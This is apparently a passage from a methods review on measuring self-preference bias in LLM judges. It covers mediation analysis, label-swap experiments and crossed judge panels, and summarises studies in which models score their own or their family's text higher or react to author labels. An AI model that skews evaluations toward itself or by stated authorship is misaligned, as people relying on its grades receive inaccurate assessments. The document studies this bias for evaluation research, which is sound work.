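Randomising authorship does not randomise quality. Imai and colleagues illustrate this problem with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The experiment tested whether the report changed students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they valued public order. Each student saw a randomly chosen report, but the student's politics could still influence both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan.

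For LLM judges, prompt difficulty can have the same role as politics. A hypothetical judge might have no bias toward its own work but add two points to every response to a hard prompt because it cannot check those answers well.

| Prompt | Author | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Other | 8 | 8 |
| Easy | Self | 9 | 9 |
| Hard | Other | 4 | 6 |
| Hard | Self | 5 | 7 |

The raw gap is 1 and comes entirely from quality. But if the analyst leaves difficulty out of the regression, a four-point rise in quality appears to raise either author's score by only two points. The one-point quality gap then appears to explain only 0.5 of the raw gap, and the other 0.5 looks like a direct effect of authorship. Adding difficulty to the regression corrects this error if quality also varies among one author's responses to equally hard prompts.

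Difficulty, topic, language and the number of acceptable answers are all properties of the prompt. Unlike researchers who study patients or students, an analyst can remove all such confounders at once by sampling several responses from each model to the same prompt and studying how the judge's scores vary among them.

Repeated sampling still does not randomise quality separately from other features, because each sample is a whole text. A model's better attempts at a prompt may also be longer or more carefully formatted. If they are longer and the judge favours length regardless of quality, the analyst will overstate how much quality affects the score.

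### Features that authorship itself causes

Length and formatting create another problem because they differ between models. One model may usually write headed lists, while another writes plain paragraphs. A list can improve a response by making its steps easier to follow, but it can also raise the score from a judge biased toward lists. Because authorship affects layout, and layout affects both quality and the verdict, the natural effects are generally not identifiable, even with a perfect record of every response's layout. Unlimited data would still not determine their values.

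Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show why with a set of structural equations, which generate each variable from its causes and a random term. With $L$ for layout, the equations are

$$L = f_L(A, \varepsilon_L), \quad M = f_M(A, L, \varepsilon_M), \quad Y = f_Y(A, L, M, \varepsilon_Y).$$

Consider what these equations require for $Y(1, M(0))$.

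1. The quality $M(0)$ is the quality under the other author, so it depends on the layout the other model would use, $L(0)$.
2. The score is the one the judge would give if it were the author, so it depends on the layout the judge's model would use, $L(1)$.
3. The average score therefore depends on how often each value of $L(0)$ occurs together with each value of $L(1)$.
4. The two are usually related, because the same features of a prompt can lead both models to write a list.
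5. A dataset with one response per prompt contains only one of the two layouts for each prompt. It shows how often each model writes lists, but not how often both would do so on the same prompt.

The ambiguity can be large even when the analyst has measured every variable without error and knows the judge's scoring rule. Suppose the judge's model shows worked steps in 60% of its responses and the other model in 40%. A response is good exactly when it shows steps, and the judge gives one point to a response that is good and shows steps. The raw gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The hypothetical response behind $Y(1, M(0))$ gets a point only on prompts where both models would show steps, which could be anywhere from 0 to 40% of prompts. As that share rises from 0 to 40%, the natural direct effect goes from −0.4 to 0 and the natural indirect effect from 0.6 to 0.2.

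Adding layout to the regression as an ordinary control doesn't solve the problem, because comparing responses with the same layout removes the part of authorship's influence that runs through layout. That part belongs to the direct effect if the analyst doesn't count layout as quality.

Language models allow a partial remedy. Both models can answer every prompt, so the analyst can count the prompts on which both show steps. In the example, this count is enough to determine the answer. With real responses, counting helps only with the features the analyst has thought to measure, and style has many features.

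*Text as Causal Mediators* (2021), by Keith and colleagues, addresses a related problem in human speech. It proposes a design for estimating how signals of a speaker's social group, such as gender, affect other people's responses directly and through separate aspects of the speaker's language. In its case study of US Supreme Court hearings, justices may interrupt female advocates more often than male advocates because of their gender, or because men and women tend to speak differently. The case study is theoretical and reports no estimates.

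The Supreme Court design treats several aspects of language as separate mediators, which requires that none of them influences another. That is doubtful for speech, where style and content are hard to separate, and equally doubtful for LLM responses, where layout can affect clarity. Keith and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a listener's perception of the speaker's gender changes how the listener perceives the language. Similarly, an LLM judge that sees a respected model's name might read an ambiguous step as correct. The name would then change perceived quality even though the text stayed the same, and this effect on the judge's score would be indirect if $M$ means perceived quality but direct if $M$ means actual quality.

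Later studies of the same hearings show that such estimates can depend heavily on the method and the controls. Cai and colleagues (2023) used transcripts going back to 1982 to compare how often each Justice interrupted men and women per thousand words, and concluded that gender had a clear and consistent effect. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) reanalysed the data with a method less sensitive to outliers, controlled for the advocate's experience and for the alignment between the argument and the Justice, and found a smaller effect of gender.

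### The cross-world condition

The cross-world condition can fail even if no ordinary confounder exists. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A gene slows walking in people who keep their natural knees, but has no such effect on an artificial joint. The same gene worsens surgical scarring, which lowers quality of life only in people who have the operation. Neither group shows any confounding, because the gene directly affects only walking speed in people without surgery and only quality of life in people with it. Yet the gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

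Prompt language could play the same role in judging. Suppose Portuguese prompts lower the quality of the other model's responses but not of the judge's own. Suppose also that the judge's own Portuguese responses contain phrasing the judge likes, whatever their quality. An analyst who examined each author's responses separately would find no confounding, even though $M(0)$ and $Y(1, m)$ both depend on the language.

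Epidemiologists distrust the cross-world condition because they can rarely check it. According to Andrews and Didelez, a check would require a crossover trial without carry-over effects, in which each person returns to exactly the original state between the two exposures. Language models come close to meeting this requirement. If the analyst holds the prompt fixed and samples the two models separately, no hidden trait of the prompt can vary, and the random choices in one model's response are independent of those in the other's. The cross-world condition then holds by construction, so the most controversial assumption in medicine may be one of the safer ones for judges. However, the analyst must then learn from each prompt separately, which makes the overlap condition much harder to meet.

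### Texts that only one model would write

Overlap fails when one author never reaches a quality level that the other does. If the judge's model always solves a certain kind of problem and the other model never does, there are no data on how the judge scores its own wrong answers to such problems, but the mediation formula requires that score. A linear regression will still produce an estimate by extending a line fitted to other prompts, and its output may not show that it has done so.

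Describing prompts in more detail makes hidden confounding less likely but overlap worse. In the extreme case, $X$ is the exact prompt and each model always returns the same text. Each author then has only one quality level per prompt, so the analyst cannot tell how the score would change if quality changed. Sampling many responses per prompt helps, but a strong model may still never produce a response as poor as a weak model's typical one.

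Chatterjee (2026) encountered this problem in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* when estimating natural effects for language models that label text. Chatterjee used 1,265 news articles to test whether an article's sentiment toward one group of topics changes the political label it receives, either directly or through its sentiment toward other topics. Human experts, Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4o-mini, both before and after fine-tuning, labeled the articles. Among the topic groups with significant effects, only foreign affairs and the Trump presidency had enough articles in common for the analysis, which left two pathways, one in each direction. Only the fine-tuned model showed significant natural direct effects.

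Chatterjee interprets this result as a learned shortcut between sentiment and ideology. Fine-tuning had also made the model the most accurate of the three at reproducing the experts' labels, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. But the study measured the sentiment of existing articles rather than changing it, so Chatterjee's interpretation assumes that positive and negative articles on a topic have no other hidden differences.

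### Quality that depends on how it arose, or on who judges it

Consistency requires a judge to give a response of quality 6 the same average score whether the author wrote it that way or an experimenter edited it down from 7. If the judge reacts differently to an inserted error than to a missing step, $Y(1, 6)$ is not a single quantity.

Mediation analysis normally assumes that one unit's outcome does not depend on another unit's treatment. Pairwise comparison breaks this assumption when each response is treated as a unit, because the judge's verdict on each response depends on the quality and style of both. An analyst can instead treat the pair as the unit and the difference in quality as the mediator, but this works only if the same difference means the same thing for two excellent responses as for two poor ones.

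For some tasks, quality may have no meaning apart from a judge. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on a judge, but a poem has no such standard. If the analyst uses the judge's own rating as the quality of a poem, then $M$ and $Y$ are the same variable, and it is meaningless to ask how one affects the other. Frauen and colleagues give a related example, in which a developer has no human labels and relies entirely on a judge that favours long responses. The effect of a design change on real usefulness is then not identifiable, and collecting more of the judge's scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Using outside raters makes $M$ and $Y$ distinct again, but introduces measurement error.

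### Other effects that need fewer assumptions

Statisticians have proposed several substitutes for the natural effects. Each avoids some of these assumptions but answers a different question.

**Controlled direct effects** require no cross-world condition, and they allow for layout that authorship causes, provided that the analyst measures it. The formula is

$$E[Y(a, m)] = \sum_x P(x) \sum_l E[Y \mid A=a, M=m, L=l, X=x]\, P(L=l \mid A=a, X=x).$$

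It takes the scores at quality $m$ for each layout and averages them over the layouts that author $a$ normally uses. The direct effect therefore still includes layout's influence on the verdict.

The controlled direct effect has no corresponding indirect effect. Subtracting it from the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the portion eliminated, which is the part of the gap that would disappear if every response had quality $m$. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, shows that this portion can be nonzero even if the treatment never changes the mediator. Suppose a judge and another model answer the same half of a set of questions correctly, so authorship has no effect on correctness, and the judge adds one point to its own correct answers. The total effect is 0.5. The controlled direct effect is 1 with every answer held correct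 and 0 with every answer held incorrect, so the portion eliminated is −0.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second.

**Interventional effects** replace the exact quality $M(0)$ with a random draw from the other model's quality levels on similar prompts. If $G(a)$ is a random draw from author $a$'s quality levels, the interventional indirect effect is

$$E[Y(1, G(1))] - E[Y(1, G(0))].$$

Because the draw is random, the analyst no longer needs to know which quality goes with which layout on the same prompt. The analyst can identify the effect even though authorship affects layout, again provided that the analyst measures layout and no other confounding remains. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that natural effects start from individuals, whereas interventional effects describe groups with the same values of the recorded variables.

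Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect may not reflect mediation, because it can be positive when no individual has an indirect effect. The same can happen with judges. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics problems, which the judge's model always gets right and the other model always gets wrong, but the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The other half are writing tasks, on which the two models always do equally well and produce good work half the time. The judge gives one point for good work on these tasks. Quality therefore explains none of the gap on any prompt. But if the analyst pools the prompts, 75% of the judge's own responses are good and 25% of the other model's are. Good work raises the score by one point on half the prompts, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25.

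VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who defend interventional effects, had already argued in 2017 that such a complete separation would be extremely unusual. A weaker separation seems quite plausible for judges, because models differ most on hard questions, where a judge is often least able to recognise a good answer. Drawing quality separately for mathematics and writing removes the false effect in the example, but the analyst has to know that this division matters. Miles also proves that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even when some individuals do have an indirect effect. The interventional effect is still a legitimate answer to the policy question of how the judge's average scores would change if its own responses had the other model's mix of quality levels.

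These disagreements disappear if authorship and quality do not interact. Miles shows that the natural indirect effect, the interventional indirect effect and the portion eliminated are equal when, within each group of similar items, the average bonus for the judge's own work is the same at every quality level. This is true even if authorship causes a confounder. Checking for an interaction is therefore worthwhile before choosing among the three effects, although the average bonus can be the same at every quality level overall and still vary with quality within groups.

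**Path-specific effects** follow particular routes through the causal diagram. With layout included, authorship can affect the verdict directly, through quality alone, through layout alone, or through layout and then quality. If layout is measured and the random terms are independent, an analyst can divide the total effect into three parts: the direct route, the route through quality alone, and the two layout routes together. The analyst generally cannot separate the two layout routes, whose combined effect is the part people most often dispute. The route through layout and then quality reflects merit, since a clear layout makes the response better, while the route through layout alone reflects the judge's liking for the layout itself.

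**Separable effects** come from dividing the treatment into components, the approach that Richardson and Rotnitzky describe. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea, which replaces hypothetical cross-world quantities with treatments that an experimenter could in principle assign. For a judge that sees author names, authorship has a label part (the name in the prompt) and a text part (the model that wrote the response). An experimenter can set them independently and obtain all four combinations. Writing $Y(\text{label}, \text{text})$, the total effect is

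$$\big(E[Y(1,0)] - E[Y(0,0)]\big) + \big(E[Y(1,1)] - E[Y(1,0)]\big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the label and the second is the effect of the text. Every term is observable.

However, the text part includes more than quality, because changing the writer also changes style. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects no longer measure mediation when the treatment causes a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Layout is such a confounder. A blind judge sees no label, so the whole gap falls into the text part and we learn nothing about quality from the split.

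### Experiments that set quality directly

An experimenter can try to control quality instead of assuming that it varies as if at random. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, warn against the intuitive approach of showing in one experiment that the treatment changes the mediator and in another that the mediator changes the outcome. Both average effects can be positive while the average indirect effect is negative, if the units that respond in one experiment differ from those that respond in the other. So evidence that a model writes better answers and, as a judge, rewards better answers does not establish that its raw gap comes from quality.

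Their **parallel design** randomly assigns each unit, which for judges would be a prompt, to one of two experiments. The first randomises only the author, which gives the total effect. The second randomises both author and quality, which gives the direct effect at each quality level. Subtracting the average direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

The subtraction is valid only if the direct effect is the same at every quality level for each individual unit. An average interaction of zero is not enough. Imai and colleagues construct a population that meets this weaker condition, yet the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. The worked example violates the stronger condition because the judge's bonus grows with quality. Without this assumption, the parallel design gives only a range of possible values for the indirect effect, though the range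 is sometimes narrow enough to determine the sign. An experiment that randomises only the author can't determine the sign when quality and verdict are both binary.

Their **crossover design** does not require the no-interaction condition. Each unit first receives one treatment, and the experimenter records the mediator and the outcome. The unit then receives the opposite treatment, with the mediator held at its first-round value. If the other model answers first, the second-round outcome is $Y(1, M(0))$. In the worked example, the judge's own responses average $c + 3.95$ and the second-round responses would average $c + 3.40$, so the indirect effect is the difference, 0.55.

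This design requires that the first round does not influence the second. With people, such carry-over is a serious risk because the first condition can become a reference point for the second. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with typically white or typically African American names. Imai and colleagues propose a variant that would use real résumés from African American applicants, first unchanged and then with a white-sounding name, so that the qualifications stay at their natural level. Since an employer might notice the same résumé twice, they suggest sending the two versions to different, randomly matched employers.

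An LLM judge needs no such precaution because an experimenter can run it on the same item in a new session, with no record of the earlier one. The experimenter can also repeat each run to average out randomness in the verdict. The crossover design is therefore easy to carry out when the treatment is the stated author, since the experimenter changes only the name on the other model's response.

When the treatment is the real author, the second round needs a text that the judge's model wrote at the other model's quality, and no such text exists yet. An experimenter could sample the judge's model repeatedly until a response of that quality appears. But a strong model's rare poor answers are unlikely to resemble its normal ones. They may break off early or contain an obvious slip, and the judge could be reacting to that. The experimenter could instead rewrite an existing response, but the rewriting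 must leave no trace that affects the verdict.

Imai and colleagues also describe encouragement designs, which are used when the experimenter can influence the mediator but not set it. For example, a random half of the prompts could include an instruction to answer without showing any working, which would lower the quality of some responses. The results would apply only to prompts where the instruction changed quality. They would also depend on two assumptions: that the instruction affects the verdict only through quality, and that it never raises quality. Leaving out the working also shortens responses, so the first assumption would fail if the judge favors long responses.

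## Changing the stated author while the text stays the same

When an experimenter changes only the stated author, neither the quality nor the style of the text can explain a difference in scores. The judge scores the same response in separate sessions, once with a note attributing it to the judge and once with a note attributing it to another model. Alternatively, the experimenter randomly assigns one of these notes to each response.

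### What a label swap identifies

Let $L$ be the stated author (1 for self, 0 for other) and $t$ a particular text. The swap measures

$$E[Y(L=1, t)] - E[Y(L=0, t)].$$

Changing the stated author while keeping the whole text fixed measures a controlled direct effect of the stated author. In the terms of separable effects, this is the effect of the label part of authorship. Estimating it requires no quality measure and no assumption about hidden confounders, because the experimenter sets both the label and the text. The effect can differ between texts, so researchers report an average over the texts they used.

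Swapping the stated author cannot detect how a judge responds to authorship it infers from style. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any text phrased the way it would phrase it. It adds the half point under both labels, so the bonus cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A judge that ignores labels completely can therefore still favour its own writing. Reacting strongly to labels also doesn't necessarily mean a judge is biased when it sees none.

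### Self and other labels without model names

Chae and colleagues wanted to keep models' reputations out of the labels and their styles out of the material. Their ten models chose story ingredients from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, so no selection contained the phrasing of the model that made it. Each selection consisted of 20 sentences. The choices still differed enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

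In the blind experiment, each judge scored every selection three times. It rated originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the ingredients give each other meaning). The researchers then fitted the regression

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}} + e.$$

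The three $u$ terms are random intercepts that adjust for each judge's severity, the general quality of each model's selections and the merits of each selection. After these adjustments, $\beta_S$ is the extra score a judge gives its own selections.

With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was +0.181 on the seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely varied their scores. On every dimension, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent numbers. Without them, $\beta_S$ was +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

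These two judges could create an apparent self-preference despite raw gaps of only +0.04 and −0.08, probably because other judges rated their selections poorly. The regression then predicts low scores for those selections, so a judge that gives everything about the same score appears to favor its own.

Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and let the size of self-preference vary among them. The average stayed at +0.181, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41, so judges one standard deviation either side of the average would be at about +0.59 and −0.23. Ten judges are too few to establish a common tendency when they differ this much, but this result doesn't show that self-preference is absent.

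For the labelled experiment, the researchers chose 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one selection by the judge's own model and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two differed by no more than 0.25 overall and one point on any dimension. The prompt then called a selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each judge scored every selection three times under each label, for 4,800 runs in total. The second regression was

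$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot \text{label} \times \text{actual} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selection}} + e,$$

where "label" is the stated source and "actual" is the true one. The four average scores show where its coefficients come from.

| Actual source | Self label | Other label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own model | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
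| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |

The label effect $\beta_L$ was +0.43, the actual-source effect $\beta_A$ was +0.02 and the interaction $\beta_{LA}$ was −0.01. Only the label effect was statistically significant. It was larger for dimensionality (+0.57) and originality (+0.53) than for tellability (+0.32) and coherence (+0.29). Dropping the two judges that barely varied their scores raised the overall label effect to +0.47.

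All ten judges scored selections higher under the self label than under the other label. Comparing each judge's scores under the two labels with its blind scores suggests where the difference came from.

| Judge | Self label minus blind | Other label minus blind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 |
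| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 (not significant) | −0.340 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 |

Six judges raised scores under the "self" label and lowered them under the "other" label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels.

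The gap between the two columns is more reliable than either column alone. Each selection received both labels, so only the label differs across a row. The blind scores come from an earlier experiment whose prompt had no sentence about authorship, and adding any such sentence might shift a judge's scores. This could explain why Llama 4 Maverick's scores dropped under both labels. The researchers also used the blind scores to choose the pairs, so chance errors in those scores influenced which selections they compared.

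A smaller replication used ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals on three topics, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges scored the proposals on a review form with scales from 1 to 10. Chae and colleagues formed 85 pairs of proposals whose blind overall scores differed by at most half a point, and repeated the label experiment on these pairs. The self label raised the overall score by 0.196, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.116.

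The overall effect was about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story selections. The feasibility result is the least certain of the four significant ones (p = 0.016), but if it holds, a self label doesn't simply make a judge more generous. The overall score alone would not have shown this. Perhaps rating a proposal as more novel also leads a judge to rate it as less feasible.

### Why the actual source appeared not to matter

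The actual-source effect of +0.02 might suggest that judges do not favour their own work unless a label tells them to. The matching procedure rules out this inference. Suppose a judge's blind score is the selection's quality $q$ plus a hidden bonus $b$ for its own selections. Pairing selections with equal blind scores means choosing them so that

$$q_{\text{self}} + b = q_{\text{other}}.$$

In the labelled experiment the judge applies the same bonus again. Under any one label, the difference between the two selections is therefore

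$$(q_{\text{self}} + b) - q_{\text{other}} = 0,$$

whatever the size of $b$. With a bonus of one point, the procedure would pair a selection of quality 4 by the judge's own model with one of quality 5 by another model. The judge would score both at 5, and $\beta_A$ would be zero despite a strong implicit self-preference.

Chae and colleagues rightly present the near-zero $\beta_A$ as a check that the matching worked. To test for implicit self-preference, they would have had to match the pairs on a quality measure that did not come from the judge. The interaction is more informative, because matching does not force it to zero. Its value of −0.01 indicates that a self label increased selection of another model's text about as much as selection of the judge's own, so the judges showed no sign of discounting false labels.

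The evidence against implicit self-preference in this study therefore comes only from the blind experiment, and it applies to material without any style. The classifier found a pattern in the judges' own selections that the judges may have been unable to detect, but ordinary responses give a judge many more clues.

### Model names carry a reputation as well as an identity

Earlier label experiments used real model names, so they mixed identity with reputation. For judge $j$ and name $n$, a simple version of the label effect is

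$$\text{effect}_j(n) = r_n + s_j \cdot [n \text{ is } j\text{'s own name}],$$

where $r_n$ is the reputation of the name and $s_j$ is the extra credit for identity. An experiment with one judge gives only the sum when the name is the judge's own.

The two parts can have opposite effects, as Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles. All three then chose the best post for each title and rated every post, first with no author named, then with the true author named, and then with two sets of false names.

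Without names, each judge chose its own posts more often than the one-third expected by chance: ChatGPT in 50% of cases, Claude in 46.7% and Gemini in 45.3%. With true names, Claude's rate rose to 60%, while ChatGPT's fell to 44.7% and Gemini's to 11.3%. If each judge had used the names only to identify and favor its own posts, all three rates should have risen. The results would make more sense if Claude had a good reputation among the judges and Gemini a poor one.

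The results with false names support this reading. Gemini chose its own posts 51.4% of the time when they carried Claude's name, while Claude chose its own only 18.5% of the time when they carried Gemini's name. Saraf and colleagues write that with the first set of false names, judges favoured the posts they believed to be their own, but their figures do not fit this. Under those names, Gemini favoured its own posts, which were labelled as Claude's, and Claude favoured its own, which were labelled as ChatGPT's. This is more consistent with a preference for the judge's own text, or for a rival's name, than with a preference for its own name.

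The study has only ten titles and reports no significance tests. It also rotated the three names together, so whenever a post gained Claude's name, the names on the competing posts changed too. The choice format magnified the effects of false names, which shifted choices by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12. When posts are close in quality, a small change in how a judge rates one can reverse many choices.

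A researcher with several judges can separate identity from reputation by also assuming that the judges hold the same opinion of each name. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) provides suitable data. Popov wrote four documents without AI and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10.

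For each judge, Popov subtracted the average score under the two rival names from the score under the judge's own family's name. The differences were −0.037 for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.099 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.046 for Gemini 4 Argon. If each name's reputation affects all three judges' scores equally, averaging the differences cancels it, because each name is added once at full weight and subtracted twice at half weight. The average is −0.03, so under this assumption the judges gave essentially no credit for their own family's name.

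The results behind that average differ greatly between documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 lower under its own name than under rival names, but scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 higher. With four documents, the average depends heavily on which ones Popov chose.

In Popov's second study, as in Ansari and colleagues' clinical rankings, the text mattered far more than the name. Three models wrote 90 texts, and each model judged all of them under neutral filenames and under model names. With neutral filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.338 higher than the other judges' scores predicted, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.551 higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.281 lower. Labeling those texts with the judge's own name instead of a rival's added only 0.018 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.157 for Gemini 4 Argon, and made no significant difference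 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The effect of naming an author also depends on how the judge learns the name. In an exploratory test on the exam answer, Claude's name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. When Popov uploaded a file through different software, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that stating who wrote a piece of code barely changed a model's rating of it, while placing the code in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation often changed the rating much more.

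A more direct way to isolate identity is to keep the name on the text fixed and change which model the judge is told it is. The name's reputation is then the same in both conditions, so its effect cancels out. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a model is told either that it is itself or that it is a rival. The results link a model's preference for its own name to its identification with that name. The experiments measure word associations, such as how readily a model pairs a name with "good", so the method still has to be tried on grading.

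### Labels for types of author

Other experiments name a type of author rather than a specific model. None of these labels singles out the judge, so the experiments measure the reputation of that type of author, not self-preference.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. They labelled each text as coming from a human, a language model or an unknown source, and added a "human expert" label for GPT-4o on the explanations. They then swapped the two labels in each pair. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 62% of pairs when it was labelled expert and the second unknown, and in 44% when the labels were reversed. Swapping the human and language-model labels on the stories shifted choices by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for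 Gemini. Overall, the judges favoured the expert label most, followed by human, language model and unknown.

Some steps in this order rest on little evidence. With 100 pairs, the differences of 4 or 5 points between the language-model and unknown labels amount to four or five net changes of verdict. The judges may have reversed more verdicts than this, because the measure subtracts one selection rate from another and changes in opposite directions cancel. The judges never mentioned the labels in their written explanations, so reading those explanations would not have revealed the bias.

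Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, varied the stated source of each answer independently of its true source. They took 150 health questions answered by professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each, similar in length and format. Eight LLM judges gave each answer a trust rating under both labels, human-written and AI-generated. All eight gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of these differences were significant. But all eight also rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals' answers.

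Like the judges, forty people who rated a sample of the answers trusted them more under the human label and trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 3.80 for answers labeled as human and 3.67 for answers labeled as AI. It was 3.85 for answers GPT-4o had actually written and 3.62 for those the professionals had written. Sun and colleagues connect the judges' preference for GPT-4o's answers with earlier findings of self-preference. But only one of the eight judges was GPT-4o, and the human raters shared the preference, so it could be explained at least as well by GPT-4o's answers being better or clearer.

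Sun and colleagues also included a placebo label, the meaningless word "[TAG]" where the source would appear, which makes it possible to distinguish a penalty for AI authorship from a bonus for human authorship. The judges' ratings under the placebo were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, which suggests that the label effect is mostly a penalty for AI authorship.

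The penalty can be large when the task is a matter of taste. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 LLM judges which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other by GPT-4. Without labels, the judges chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time. With true labels the rate fell to 29.8%, and with the labels swapped it rose to 64.1%. Swapping the labels therefore changed the rate by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 points for 556 human participants. The effect was similar when the labels did not name Queneau and instead read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", which suggests that his fame was not responsible.

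An author label can sway a judge even when the task has a clear standard of correctness. One of Haverals and Martin's styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's passage used it nine times. The judges still chose that passage in 63.9% of runs when it had the human label, up from 28.9% with its true label. By contrast, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that three LLMs' assessments of comments containing logical fallacies were more stable across source labels than human participants' assessments.

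These results also make Chae and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret. Their labels avoided model names, but "another language model" identifies the author as an AI and "your own selection" does not. If judges penalise text that the prompt attributes to a language model, some of the drop under the "another language model" label may be a penalty for AI authorship rather than for someone else's work. The penalty would cancel if the judge also treated its own selections as a language model's, but the design doesn't ensure this. Replacing the self label with "a selection by a language model, namely you" would mention the type of author in both conditions and leave only the difference between self and other.

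## Changing the judge while the text stays the same

An experimenter can also keep the text fixed and change the judge. In a crossed panel, several models answer the same prompts, and every judge grades every author's responses without seeing who wrote them. If two judges score the same text differently, the difference must come from the judges or from chance, because the text's quality is the same for both.

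### Separating an author's quality from a judge's preference

Let $P(j,c)$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to author $c$. Awuni and colleagues write it as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, the judge effect $a_j$ is the judge's severity, and the author effect $b_c$ reflects how well the author does with the whole panel. The interaction $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra credit that judge $j$ gives author $c$. The judge effects sum to zero, as do the author effects, and the interactions sum to zero for each judge and for each author.

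Suppose the same $k$ models, or model families, act as both judges and authors. Comparing authors within one judge $f$ gives

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}).$$

This is the raw gap, in which severity cancels but the author effect remains. The author effects sum to zero, so the other authors' average effect is $-b_f/(k-1)$, which gives the factor $k/(k-1)$.

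Comparing judges on one author gives

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(a_f + \gamma_{ff}).$$

Now the author's quality cancels and severity remains. In pairwise comparisons severity is zero, because every judge has exactly one win to award per pair. Strict rankings remove it in the same way. With ratings, the analyst has to subtract both main effects:

$$\gamma_{ff} = P(f,f) - \bar{P}_{\text{judge } f} - \bar{P}_{\text{author } f} + \bar{P}.$$

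### Family preference among four model families

Awuni and colleagues used judges and authors from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. No judge graded its own responses, so the study measures family preference. Four judges compared responses from all six pairs of families, in both orders, on each of 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A family's support is the share of its comparisons that it won, counting a tie as half a win.

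| Family | Support from own family's judge | Mean support from other judges | Difference between judges | Difference within own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
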